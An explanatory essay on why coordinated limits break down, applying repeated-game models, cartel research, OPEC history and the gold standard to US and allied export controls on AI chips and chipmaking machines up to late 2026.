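# Why States and Firms Abandon Coordinated Limits on AI Chips and Computing

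## What is being limited, and what counts as defection

In coordinated restraint, several parties each hold back something they could profitably sell, build or use, on the understanding that the others do too. Oil producers do this when they agree on output quotas, as the naval powers did in the 1920s when they capped their battleship fleets. Since 2022 the United States and some of its allies have applied the same idea to *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, by withholding advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China. Some leaders of the AI industry also want the top developers to slow down together.

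Arrangements like these tend to break down when a recession, a shortage, a trade war or a rival's sudden advance changes what parties lose by holding back. A party that departs from such an arrangement, openly or quietly, *defects*. The term comes from game theory and is neutral, since leaving a limit may be a mistake, a sound correction or a sovereign choice.

### Chips, machines and rented computing

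Training an AI model consists mostly of an enormous number of multiplications, and an AI chip is a processor that performs many of them at once. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the chips at the centre of the export disputes. Nvidia names its chips by generation (Hopper, then Blackwell, then Rubin), and its H200, a Hopper chip, is two generations behind the leading family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia designs the H200, and TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it.

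TSMC in turn depends on other companies' machines. The most important are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Japan's Tokyo Electron sells tools for other steps, such as etching. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe how SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reached the 7-nanometre generation with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the silicon several times. They add that SMIC reportedly made 5-nanometre chips at low yields and high cost. Withholding EUV machines has made SMIC's progress slower and more expensive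 but has not stopped it.

Suppliers are few mainly because entry is expensive. ASML spent about two decades developing EUV before chipmakers used it in volume, and only a handful of customers can afford the machines, so a second entrant would have to spend as much with no assured buyers. A leading-edge chip factory costs well over ten billion dollars and pays only if it runs close to full. Specialisation has also spread the work over many countries. CSIS cites an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its customer. Having few suppliers makes a limit feasible because few governments have to agree, but it also means that one departure can undo the limit.

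A company can use chips it does not own through *remote access*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the customer uses the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting capacity, and never receives the hardware. Esposito and Sergi mention a Shanghai start-up that gained access to Nvidia's Blackwell systems through an arrangement routed via Indonesia.

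### Supplier coalitions and mutual limits

A *supplier coalition* is a group of countries that withhold an input from a third party. The one around AI chips began with the United States alone, which on 7 October 2022 restricted sales to China of high-end AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. An American official conceded to Reuters that the controls would become less effective if other countries did not join. In June 2023 the Netherlands issued a regulation requiring licences to export chipmaking machines it had not previously controlled, and the same year Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment.

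No treaty binds the three governments. CSIS refers to a "reported deal", and each government acted under its own law, which in Japan's case dated from 1949. The existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, could not have been used to coordinate these limits. Additions to its lists need the consensus of all members, including Russia, and its founding document rules out measures directed against any state. Outsiders therefore have no agreed public text they can use to check whether a member of the chip coalition has kept its word.

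In a *mutual limit*, rivals restrict themselves. China is the target of the supplier coalition, but under a mutual limit on AI development it would give something up in return for American restraint. So far such limits exist only as proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, called for slower gains in capability so that work on safety could keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with China, where he sees secret non-compliance as the problem to solve.

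Governments have stopped well short of that. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They have also agreed verbally that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement contains this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agreement covers one use of AI and does not limit how fast either country can develop it.

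### Licences, and how far they reach

An *export control* is a legal rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on chips. Some apply to items on the Commerce Control List. Others apply to companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, which sellers may supply only with a licence. Controls can also apply to a purpose, such as making advanced chips in China, or to a service, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a Chinese chip factory even if no American goods are involved.

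How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on how officials review applications. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse unless the applicant can overcome a strong default against approval. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh each application on its merits, often against set conditions. One chip can fall under both standards. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that the change covers only exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China from elsewhere, or to transfer them within China, still face a presumption of denial.

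An *extraterritorial control* restricts sales by foreign companies. The main American one, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, covers foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines containing any American-origin chip. It defines origin so broadly that CSIS thinks this covers effectively every chip on earth. A manufacturer with no American operations can therefore need an American licence to sell its own product. No ally has a meaningful equivalent, though China has given itself extraterritorial powers. These rules make defection harder to define, because an ally whose companies restrict sales to comply with American law may never have agreed to any limits.

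### Loud and quiet ways of leaving

The most visible form of defection is formal exit, in which a government repeals its rule, as the Netherlands would if it revoked its 2023 regulation, or announces that it no longer considers itself bound. Everyone sees the change at once and can respond.

When a limit has an end date, a government can abandon it without breaking any term by refusing to extend it. In the trade truce between the United States and China, for example, each side has suspended some of its own export controls until a set date. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends licence requirements to foreign companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists, and Beijing suspended restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals that many magnets and electronic parts need.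 In November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions by two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the American suspension through 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the Chinese extension.

Waivers allow sales that a rule would otherwise block, while the rule stays in force. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Whether sales on that scale count as defection depends on what the other coalition members understood the limit to cover.

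Slack enforcement is harder to see because the text of the rule does not change. An agency may inspect little, fine rarely, or let it be known that it will not apply a rule. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued that January. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

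Companies can weaken a limit while obeying it. A control on chips needs a performance threshold, and a designer can aim just below it. After October 2022 Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that gave, in BIS's judgement, "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS did not restrict these chips until October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these chip models to train R1, whose release in January 2025 caused American technology shares to fall. The longer a government leaves the threshold unchanged, the more it contributes to this kind of defection.

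The least open form of defection is private evasion that a government tolerates, such as smuggling, the use of front companies, or shipments through third countries. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Such evidence indicates that the developers got the chips or access to them, but it does not show that any government looked away. From outside, it is hard to tell a government that will not stop smugglers from one that cannot. BIS nonetheless threatens to act against governments that allow it. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its rule on rented computing that took effect in November 2026, BIS commits to watching for countries that "tolerate evasion"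 and lists import restrictions among the possible consequences.

When computing is rented, it can be unclear whether anyone has evaded the limits. According to WilmerHale, BIS once advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. Its October 2023 rule barred exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not spell out whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS took the position in November 2026 that the 2023 rule had covered rentals all along. A data centre operator that rented to a Chinese customer in 2024 may therefore have broken the law while following published guidance.

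A change of policy breaks a promise only if somebody made one. The United States never promised China that it would keep denying it chips, and its obligations to the Netherlands and Japan depend on an understanding that none of the three governments has published. The circumstances that justify a limit can also change. In a statement from BIS (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the H200 decision on the ground that export controls should evolve with technology, and a limit on a chip that has since fallen two generations behind does protect less than it once did. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, disagreed, telling Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. They disagree about whether loosening the limit was wise, which is a separate question from whether it was a defection. To judge the second question, it helps to ask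 whether other parties had relied on the limit and whether they had any warning of the change.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the temptation to defect is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two parties each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to hold back or to cheat. Four payoffs describe what one of them can get:

- T, from cheating while the other holds back
- C, when both hold back
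- R, when both cheat
- S, from holding back while the other cheats

The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when T > C > R > S. Many textbooks use R for the reward of cooperation, but R has a different meaning here.

Suppose two countries can each sell China a similar machine. A country earns T = 5 if it sells while the other withholds, C = 3 if both withhold, R = 1 if both sell, and S = 0 if it withholds while the other sells. Each country earns more by selling, whatever the other does, so two self-interested governments both sell and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both withheld. Quiet forms of defection are attempts to keep earning T for as long as possible, since a partner who hasn't noticed the cheating keeps withholding.

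These numbers describe a single round, and parties that expect to deal with each other again have reasons to pass up T. Also, not every limit has this structure. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. In a strict prisoner's dilemma that confidence would not be enough, because a party sure of its rival's restraint still gains by cheating. Confidence is enough where C exceeds T, for instance because both governments fear losing control of AI more than they want to win. Wagman's proposal also includes enforceable brakes, which would matter in either case because they lower T.

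The value of S is also disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. An American slowdown would leave them less to copy. If that is right, holding back alone hurts the United States less than people commonly suppose, and it could regulate without waiting for an agreement. The estimate depends on how much of China's progress comes from following, which is hard to measure.

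### The record since 2022, and the limits in force

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | CSIS |
| 2023 | Netherlands and Japan add licence requirements for chipmaking machines; US tightens its own rules in October | CSIS |
| December 2024 | US adds 140 companies to the Entity List and widens its extraterritorial rule | CSIS |
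| January 2025 | US issues the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS |
| October 2025 | US and China agree to suspend the Affiliates Rule and rare-earth restrictions | Mondaq |
| January 2026 | US moves H200-class chips to case-by-case review | BIS |
| September 2026 | US and China agree to extend their truce to January 2027 | Mondaq |
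| November 2026 | US restricts rented computing and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS |

In early December 2026 the American controls are the widest in force. Nvidia may not sell Blackwell or Rubin chips to China. It may sell the H200 under licence, but it told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chip, and Beijing has restricted its import. Since 19 November exporters have also needed a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. New licence requirements cover advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists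 the United Arab Emirates. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS dropped its control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but kept the worldwide reach of its extraterritorial rule for chips.

On the allied side, as of April 2026, ASML could not sell EUV machines to China but could still sell DUV machines to most Chinese factories. The Affiliates Rule and China's newer rare-earth controls remain suspended until January 2027. No mutual limit on AI development is in force between any governments.

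## How a shock changes what cheating pays

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two self-interested governments both break the limit and sell. But most limits last for years, and a government that cheats this year has to deal with the same partner next year. Economists developed the repeated version of the game mainly to explain how firms fix prices without a contract. The same model applies to tariffs, oil quotas and export controls.

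### The condition for a self-enforcing agreement

An agreement is *self-enforcing* when no outside court can compel the parties to keep it, but each does because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. The governments that withhold chipmaking machines from China have to rely on this kind of agreement, since none of them can sue another for selling.

Suppose each party holds back as long as the other does, and if either cheats, both sell freely from then on. A party that keeps the agreement gets C in every round. A party that cheats gets T once, before its partner reacts, and R in every round after that. Comparing the two requires a *discount factor*, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values next period's gains against today's. With δ = 0.6, a gain of 10 next year is worth 6 today, and the same gain a year later is worth 3.6. The weights on all future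 rounds (δ + δ² + δ³ and so on) add up to δ/(1 − δ). The two choices are therefore worth:

- Keeping the agreement: C + [δ/(1 − δ)] × C
- Cheating: T + [δ/(1 − δ)] × R

Keeping it pays at least as well when

T − C ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (C − R)

The left side is the one-time gain from cheating. The right side is the present value of what the cheater loses later, which in each future round is the payoff from mutual restraint minus the payoff from mutual defection.

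The earlier example of two countries selling machines, on a larger scale, has C = 10, R = 4 and T = 16. With δ = 0.6, a country gains 6 by cheating. The multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 1.5, so the later loss is 1.5 × 6 = 9, and the agreement holds. It would stop holding if δ fell below 0.5.

The condition leaves out S, the payoff from holding back while the other party cheats, because a party that trusts its partner never expects to get S. Once it suspects that the partner is about to cheat, it does better by selling than by holding back. An agreement that satisfies the condition can therefore still collapse if one party fears that the other will cheat.

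The discount factor δ depends on both interest rates and how likely parties think the agreement is to last. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of price-fixing cartels, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) write it as δ = e^(−rτ), where r is the interest rate and τ the time between rounds. With interest at 5 percent and one round a year, δ is about 0.95, and a party in the example that cheated would give up 117 to gain 6. If interest were the only consideration, hardly any agreement would fail. But a government that sees a 37 percent chance each year that the limit will lapse for unrelated reasons, such as an election or the target country learning to make the withheld good itself, acts as if δ were 0.6, even at 5 percent interest.

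The time between rounds is also the time a partner takes to notice cheating and respond. If the partner needs two rounds, the cheater collects T twice. In the example, the gain from cheating then rises to 9.6 and the later loss shrinks to 5.4, so an agreement that would hold with prompt detection fails.

### Four shocks to the same agreement

The table starts from the example and changes one term at a time.

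| Shock | Gain from cheating now | Later loss | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| A demand surge doubles the gain from cheating | 12 | 9 | No |
| A lasting slump halves the future gain from restraint | 6 | 4.5 | No |
| A brief slump halves only today's gain from cheating | 3 | 9 | Yes, more firmly |
| A party grows impatient (δ falls to 0.45) | 6 | 4.9 | No |

A recession can strengthen or weaken a limit, depending on how it changes the immediate gain from cheating and the future value of the agreement, and for how long. In a brief slump, there is little to gain by cheating because customers are buying less, and the agreement will be as valuable as ever once they return.

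The lasting slump breaks the agreement only because the gain from cheating today has not yet fallen. A machine maker might have a large Chinese order available now and expect few such orders next year. If the slump halved today's gain as well, the comparison would be 3 against 4.5 and the agreement would hold. A shock that shrinks every payoff by the same proportion does not change whether cheating is worthwhile. On this reasoning, the agreement is in more danger when parties expect business to get worse than at the bottom of the slump.

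A party can become impatient because of its own troubles, even if the market stays the same. A firm that may not survive the year has little reason to protect profits in later years, and a government facing an election or a budget crisis may be in a similar position.

### Booms that everyone can see

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, argued that price wars break out in booms. Economists had long believed that they break out in recessions, when firms with idle plants grow desperate for sales. In the paper's model, several identical firms collude on price. Each round, every firm sees how strong demand is before setting its price, and a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market.

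Suppose five firms collude and each earns 10 in a normal year. A firm that cheats earns almost 50 that year, a gain of about 40. Its rivals then price at cost permanently, so it loses its share of all future collusive profits. Demand in one year does not predict demand in the next, so this loss is the same in good years and bad. If the loss is 60, no firm cheats in a normal year. If a boom doubles profits, cheating gains about 80, which exceeds the loss, and the firms can no longer sustain the full monopoly price.

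The firms foresee this and lower the price before anyone cheats. Each then earns 15 instead of 20, which brings the gain from cheating back down to 60. In the model, prices rise with demand up to a threshold and fall beyond it. This orderly loosening preserves the agreement, though from outside it looks like a price war.

The result depends on the boom being temporary. Rotemberg and Saloner point out that if firms also expected high demand in the future, the threat of losing those profits might keep them colluding now. The result also depends on the cheat being able to serve the extra customers. When each additional unit costs more to make, a cheat will take only part of the market, and at very high demand the temptation can shrink again. Rotemberg and Saloner also construct a case in which firms choose quantities instead of prices and a boom makes cheating less attractive.

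*What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of the cartel literature by Levenstein and Suslow (2006), describes work by Staiger and Wolak, who added a stage at which firms choose their capacity. They concluded that the old belief that price wars happen when demand is slack fits best where capacity is expensive and firms often reach its limits. Chipmaking is one of these industries because its factories are expensive to leave idle. A chipmaker would gain a lot from selling to a forbidden customer when its machines are idle, but little when its order book is full.

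Rotemberg and Saloner looked for evidence in the railroads that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s under a cartel. An index of how far members departed from the agreement was highest in 1881, 1884 and 1885. The railroads shipped between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat in those years, against 4.1 million or less in the other years from 1880 to 1886. The price cuts might have caused the heavy shipments, so they also looked at two influences on demand that no railroad controlled. These were the size of the national grain harvest and how long the Straits of Mackinac stayed closed to the ships that competed with the trains. The straits were closed for 58 days in both 1883 and 1884, but the harvest was 12 percent smaller in 1883 than in 1884, when the price war came.

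Seven years of data cannot prove much, but cement price data cover a longer period. Between 1947 and 1981, an extra percentage point of American economic growth was associated with a fall of about half a percent to one percent in the real price of cement, even though the industry was known for cartels that supposedly broke up in recessions. The evidence across manufacturing industries is weaker. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little support for price wars in either booms or recessions. In industries with high profit margins, however, prices moved against the business cycle more than elsewhere, as Rotemberg and Saloner had predicted.

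### Slumps that look like cheating

Rotemberg and Saloner assume that every firm can see the state of demand. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that can see neither demand nor one another's output. These firms see only the market price, and a low price may mean that a firm has oversold or that customers are buying less. The firms therefore agree on a *trigger price*. When the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of rounds, then return to restraint.

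In equilibrium no firm cheats. Producing more would raise a firm's profit today, but also the chance that the price falls below the trigger price, and the agreed output levels are those at which these two effects balance. Price wars still happen because demand sometimes falls. The firms can work out that weak demand caused the low price, but they carry out the punishment anyway, because each firm would start to oversell if low prices had no consequences.

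The worked example shows how this uncertainty weakens deterrence. With C = 10, R = 4, T = 16 and δ = 0.6, cheating brings an immediate gain of 6, while certain punishment reduces a cheat's discounted future payoffs by 9. If punishment is uncertain, its probability must be at least two-thirds to deter cheating. If false alarms also end cooperation permanently in 10 percent of rounds in which everyone complied, the agreement is worth less to its members, so they have less to lose by cheating. The probability of punishment after cheating must then be about 87 percent to deter it.

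In Green and Porter's model, all firms sell the same good at the same price, so they cannot single out a suspected cheater and have to punish everyone. They also give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. Members of a chip coalition also struggle to identify the source of a leak, but they can question each other and inspect shipments. Similarly, 80 percent of the 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 study exchanged figures on sales, production and prices. Rivals developing AI in secret would find it harder to monitor each other.

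Porter expected the railroad cartel to break down after unexpectedly weak demand, as his model with Green predicts, but Rotemberg and Saloner report that his estimates did not support this. Both models can still be sound, because Rotemberg and Saloner's covers booms that members can see, which raise the gain from cheating, while Green and Porter's covers slumps that members cannot see, which make honest members look like cheats.

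### Import surges and the business cycle

A country that buys a large share of a good can gain from taxing imports of it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers and so pay part of the tax. Every large importer is tempted to do this, but all are worse off if they all do. In *A Theory of Managed Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (1988) modelled two countries that keep tariffs low because each threatens to return to high tariffs permanently if the other raises its own.

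The gain from a surprise tariff depends on how much the country is importing, so the temptation to cheat is greatest when imports surge. *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements* (Bown and Crowley, 2013) sets out a simple version with straight-line supply and demand, in which the gain grows with the square of the trade volume, so doubling imports quadruples it. The two countries can sustain free trade up to a threshold volume. Above it, they can keep cooperating only if they allow a tariff that rises with the surge. For example, if the threshold is 3 and the volume reaches 5, the cooperative tariff is 1 in the model's units, compared with 2.5 without any cooperation.

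In Bagwell and Staiger's model, countries raise tariffs moderately to keep the agreement, because a moderate increase removes the reason for a larger one. Whether such an increase counts as defection depends on what the trading partner understood the agreement to allow, and the same is true of chip waivers. Trade treaties contain escape clauses that record these understandings.

The model implies that a surge brings more protection in a sector where trade is normally steady, because countries have more to lose from a permanent tariff war in a sector where trade swings widely. It also implies that countries that trade in many goods may be able to use a strong agreement on one good to support a weaker agreement on another. If a country would lose far more than it gained by cheating on the first, the threat of losing that agreement can help deter it from cheating on the second. Allies that share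 intelligence and defence arrangements might maintain an export limit in this way, provided that a breach would put those arrangements at risk.

In *Protection and the Business Cycle* (1995), Bagwell and Staiger concluded that countries can sustain lower tariffs in a boom than in a recession, even though a boom also increases imports. Trade grows quickly in a boom, and the prospect of further growth makes a trade agreement more valuable. A one-off jump in imports leads to higher tariffs because it increases the immediate temptation to break the agreement without increasing the agreement's future value. Two countries could therefore respond in opposite ways to the same rise in imports, depending on whether each expects it to continue.

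Bown and Crowley tested the surge model on American tariffs from 1997 to 2006. They studied antidumping duties, which a government imposes on goods it judges unfairly cheap, and safeguards, which temporarily protect an industry from a rise in imports. Their data covered about 82,000 combinations of country, industry and year, drawn from 49 trading partners and 283 industries. The average chance of a new antidumping duty was 0.17 percent. They then estimated how this chance changed when each factor rose by one standard deviation, a sizeable but not extreme change.

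| Influence, raised by one standard deviation | Chance of a new antidumping duty | Change from average |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of imports from the country | 0.23% | +35% |
| Insensitivity of supply and demand to price | 0.32% | +88% |
| Usual volatility of import growth | 0.04% | −76% |

All three changes are in the direction the model predicts. Price-insensitive goods should face tariffs because foreign sellers absorb more of the tax and domestic buyers cut back less.

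The import-growth result is the weakest evidence of the three. Trade law allows these tariffs only when imports have injured a domestic industry, so duties would follow import surges even if governments gave no thought to preserving an agreement. Price sensitivity is a better test because it is not part of the legal criteria, but the evidence for it is less secure. When Bown and Crowley added controls for steel and chemicals, its effect fell from nearly doubling the chance of a tariff to raising it by 22 percent. Steel made up 1.3 percent of their observations but 26.7 percent of the antidumping duties, which suggests that lobbying by a well-organised industry explains part of the pattern. The volatility result lost its statistical significance when they allowed for correlated errors within industries and within countries. The study therefore supports the model but does not rule out a simpler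 political explanation.

Recessions also seem to have mattered, at least for a time. *Import protection, business cycles, and exchange rates* (Crowley and Bown, 2013) found that rising unemployment led to substantially more new import protection in five industrialised economies between 1988 and 2008.

### What ends price-fixing cartels

Cartels are a useful test because their agreements are usually illegal, so members have to enforce them without the courts. Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 study covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted seven years or more. Just under 10 percent ended within two years, and a third of those that lasted more than five years lasted more than ten. Convicted cartels are not a representative sample, because one that collapses within months may never be prosecuted.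 Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey of many studies gives an average of about five years, with many cartels breaking up in less than a year and many others lasting between five and ten.

Cheating ended few of the 81 cartels. Prosecutors broke up almost 80 percent of them. Of the others, Levenstein and Suslow attribute the end of six mainly to cheating, and in many more cartels members cheated from time to time without ending the cartel. In the 2006 survey, the most frequent causes of failure are entry by outsiders and disputes over how to adjust the agreement. Entry can end a cartel quickly. Chinese producers of vitamin B6 held 3 percent of the world market in 1991 and 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel's members decided to stop. An outsider's growth lowers C for every member until there is little left to protect. For a coalition that withholds chipmaking machines, the equivalent would be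 a Chinese company that learns to build them.

Prosecution is only partly an outside event, because the authorities offer leniency to members that confess, and a member that is ready to leave the cartel can apply for it. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment over vitamins, gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, but did not mention another in methylglucamine. Monsanto, a large methionine producer, had refused to join the methionine cartel, which by then had little effect on prices, so C − R had shrunk to almost nothing. In methylglucamine, the cartel's two members controlled the entire world market, and C − R was large.

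Levenstein and Suslow also tested impatience directly by measuring, for each cartel and year, how easily the financially weakest member could pay the interest on its debts. Members on the verge of bankruptcy were too impatient to sustain collusion, but changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect. Both results fit the example. If the interest rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, a cheat would still lose 57 to gain 6, whereas a firm that may not exist next year has a discount factor close to zero. For a coalition of governments, the comparable warning sign would be a crisis in one member, which might not show up in any average for the group.

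A third of the cartels in the sample had rules for compensating members whose sales fell short of their quotas, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. The 19 percent that punished a member were significantly more likely to break up. That finding fits poorly with Green and Porter's model, in which price wars help keep a cartel together. But the punishments may not have caused the breakups, since cartels whose members are already quarrelling have more reason to punish.

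Studies of cartels and the business cycle have reached different conclusions, and the inequality does not imply that they should agree. According to Levenstein and Suslow, one study of American export cartels between 1918 and 1965 found more failures in downturns that firms could anticipate and no significant effect from surprises. Another linked instability to rapid growth in demand. A third found that economic volatility in either direction shortened cartels' lives, with the Great Depression and the Second World War outweighing everything else.

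### Oil quotas

Governments that limit oil production resemble a chip coalition more than firms do. Levenstein and Suslow left state-run cartels such as OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, out of their sample because such cartels also pursue national economic stability and political influence. A minister may accept a loss that a company's directors would not, which makes the payoffs harder to measure.

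OPEC introduced output quotas in 1982. High prices had reduced consumption and attracted new producers, including in the North Sea, and several members sold more than their quotas or gave hidden discounts. Saudi Arabia compensated by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to roughly 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. In the model's terms, it received S round after round. Late in 1985 it stopped compensating, offered refiners prices that guaranteed them a profit, and raised production sharply. The price of oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel to about $10 in 1986, and that December the members agreed on new quotas.

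Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey cites an argument by the economist Mukesh Eswaran that a low-cost producer can hold a cartel together through a recession by cutting its own output, which keeps weaker members in business and willing to cooperate. Saudi Arabia did this for about four years. The policy suits a short slump, after which the producer can recover its sales. But the slump in demand for OPEC's oil did not end, and Saudi Arabia had less to gain from waiting each year.

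In March 2020 an agreement to limit oil output between OPEC, Russia and several other producers, together known as OPEC+, collapsed within days. As the pandemic spread, Saudi Arabia and its partners proposed a further cut of 1.5 million barrels a day. Russia refused on 6 March. Many in its oil industry objected that earlier cuts had mainly helped American shale producers, who had never joined the agreement. Saudi Arabia then cut its prices and announced that it would pump at a record rate, and on 9 March oil prices had their steepest one-day fall since the Gulf War of 1991.

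Five weeks later the same governments agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, the largest reduction they had ever made. The pandemic had become so severe that a price war was ruinous, with storage tanks filling up and nowhere to send the extra oil. In the inequality, R had fallen further than C. If C drops from 10 to 7 while R drops from 4 to −2, the gain from restraint in each future round rises from 6 to 9, and the later loss from cheating rises from 9 to 13.5. The deeper shock therefore helped restore an agreement that a moderate one had broken. President Trump had also pressed both Saudi Arabia and Russia to settle, so the change in payoffs does not fully explain the agreement.

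## The gold standard and tariffs, 1929 to 1936

Unlike an oil quota, which restricts what a government sells, the gold standard restricted how a government could respond to a recession at home. During the Depression it conflicted with a looser commitment to keep trade open. Most governments could not keep both commitments, and those that maintained their currencies' gold value tended to restrict trade.

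### What a country on gold could not do

A country on the gold standard fixed its currency's value as a weight of gold, and its central bank promised to exchange money for gold at that rate. Exchange rates between such currencies hardly moved, and a pound bought about $4.86. The central bank also had to hold gold in some proportion to the money it issued, so it had to tighten credit when it lost gold. Most of the warring countries suspended these rules during the First World War, in effect using an escape clause, and returned to gold in the 1920s, Britain in 1925 and France in 1928. The gold standard was a form of coordinated restraint because each member gave up the option of devaluing its currency on the understanding that the others did too.

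A central bank normally fights a recession by cutting interest rates. If one country on gold did this alone, investors moved their money abroad for a better return and took gold with them, until the central bank had to raise rates again. Higher public spending might have helped, but almost every government believed in balancing its budget even in a slump. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, describe the three options that remained:

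- **Deflation.** A country could push down wages and prices until its exports were cheap enough to bring gold back. This was slow, because workers resisted wage cuts, and it made debts heavier because borrowers owed fixed sums of money. Several governments fell while trying it.
- **Restrictions on trade and payments.** A country could limit spending on imports with tariffs, with quotas on quantity, or with exchange controls, which require a permit to obtain foreign currency.
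- **Leaving gold.** The currency would fall, exports would become cheaper, and the central bank could cut interest rates.

The condition for a self-enforcing agreement shows why deflation was hard to sustain. In the earlier example, the payoffs were C = 10 for mutual restraint, T = 16 for cheating and R = 4 for mutual defection. Suppose a slump that members cannot fight lowers C to 7 and doesn't change T or R. The gain from leaving rises from 6 to 9, and the later loss falls from 9 to 4.5. Most shocks in the previous section changed either the gain or the loss, but a commitment that blocks recovery raises the gain and reduces the loss.

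From the start, governments were less committed to open trade than to the gold standard. In the late 1920s many signed two-way treaties in which each country promised the other its lowest tariff rates, and in 1927 the League of Nations held a conference to prepare a joint reduction of trade barriers.

### From Smoot–Hawley to the end of the gold bloc

In June 1930 the United States enacted the Smoot–Hawley tariff, which raised the average duty on dutiable imports from 40 to 47 percent. Eichengreen and Irwin give it a smaller part in the collapse of world trade than people often do. A congressional committee had set most of the rates in early 1929, before the downturn, so the tariff was hardly a response to the Depression. It raised the price of the affected imports by about 6 percent, and only 6 percent of Europe's exports went to the United States. Canada and a handful of European countries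 retaliated, and the tariff helped spoil talks on a European tariff truce, but relatively few countries raised their tariffs over the following months.

The wave came after the financial crisis of summer 1931, which began with the failure of Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt. Germany's government depended on foreign loans, and when lenders stopped lending, the country began to run out of gold. Devaluing the mark would have made war reparations harder to pay, because Germany owed them in dollars of fixed gold content, and Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. The government imposed exchange controls instead, and Hungary did the same in July.

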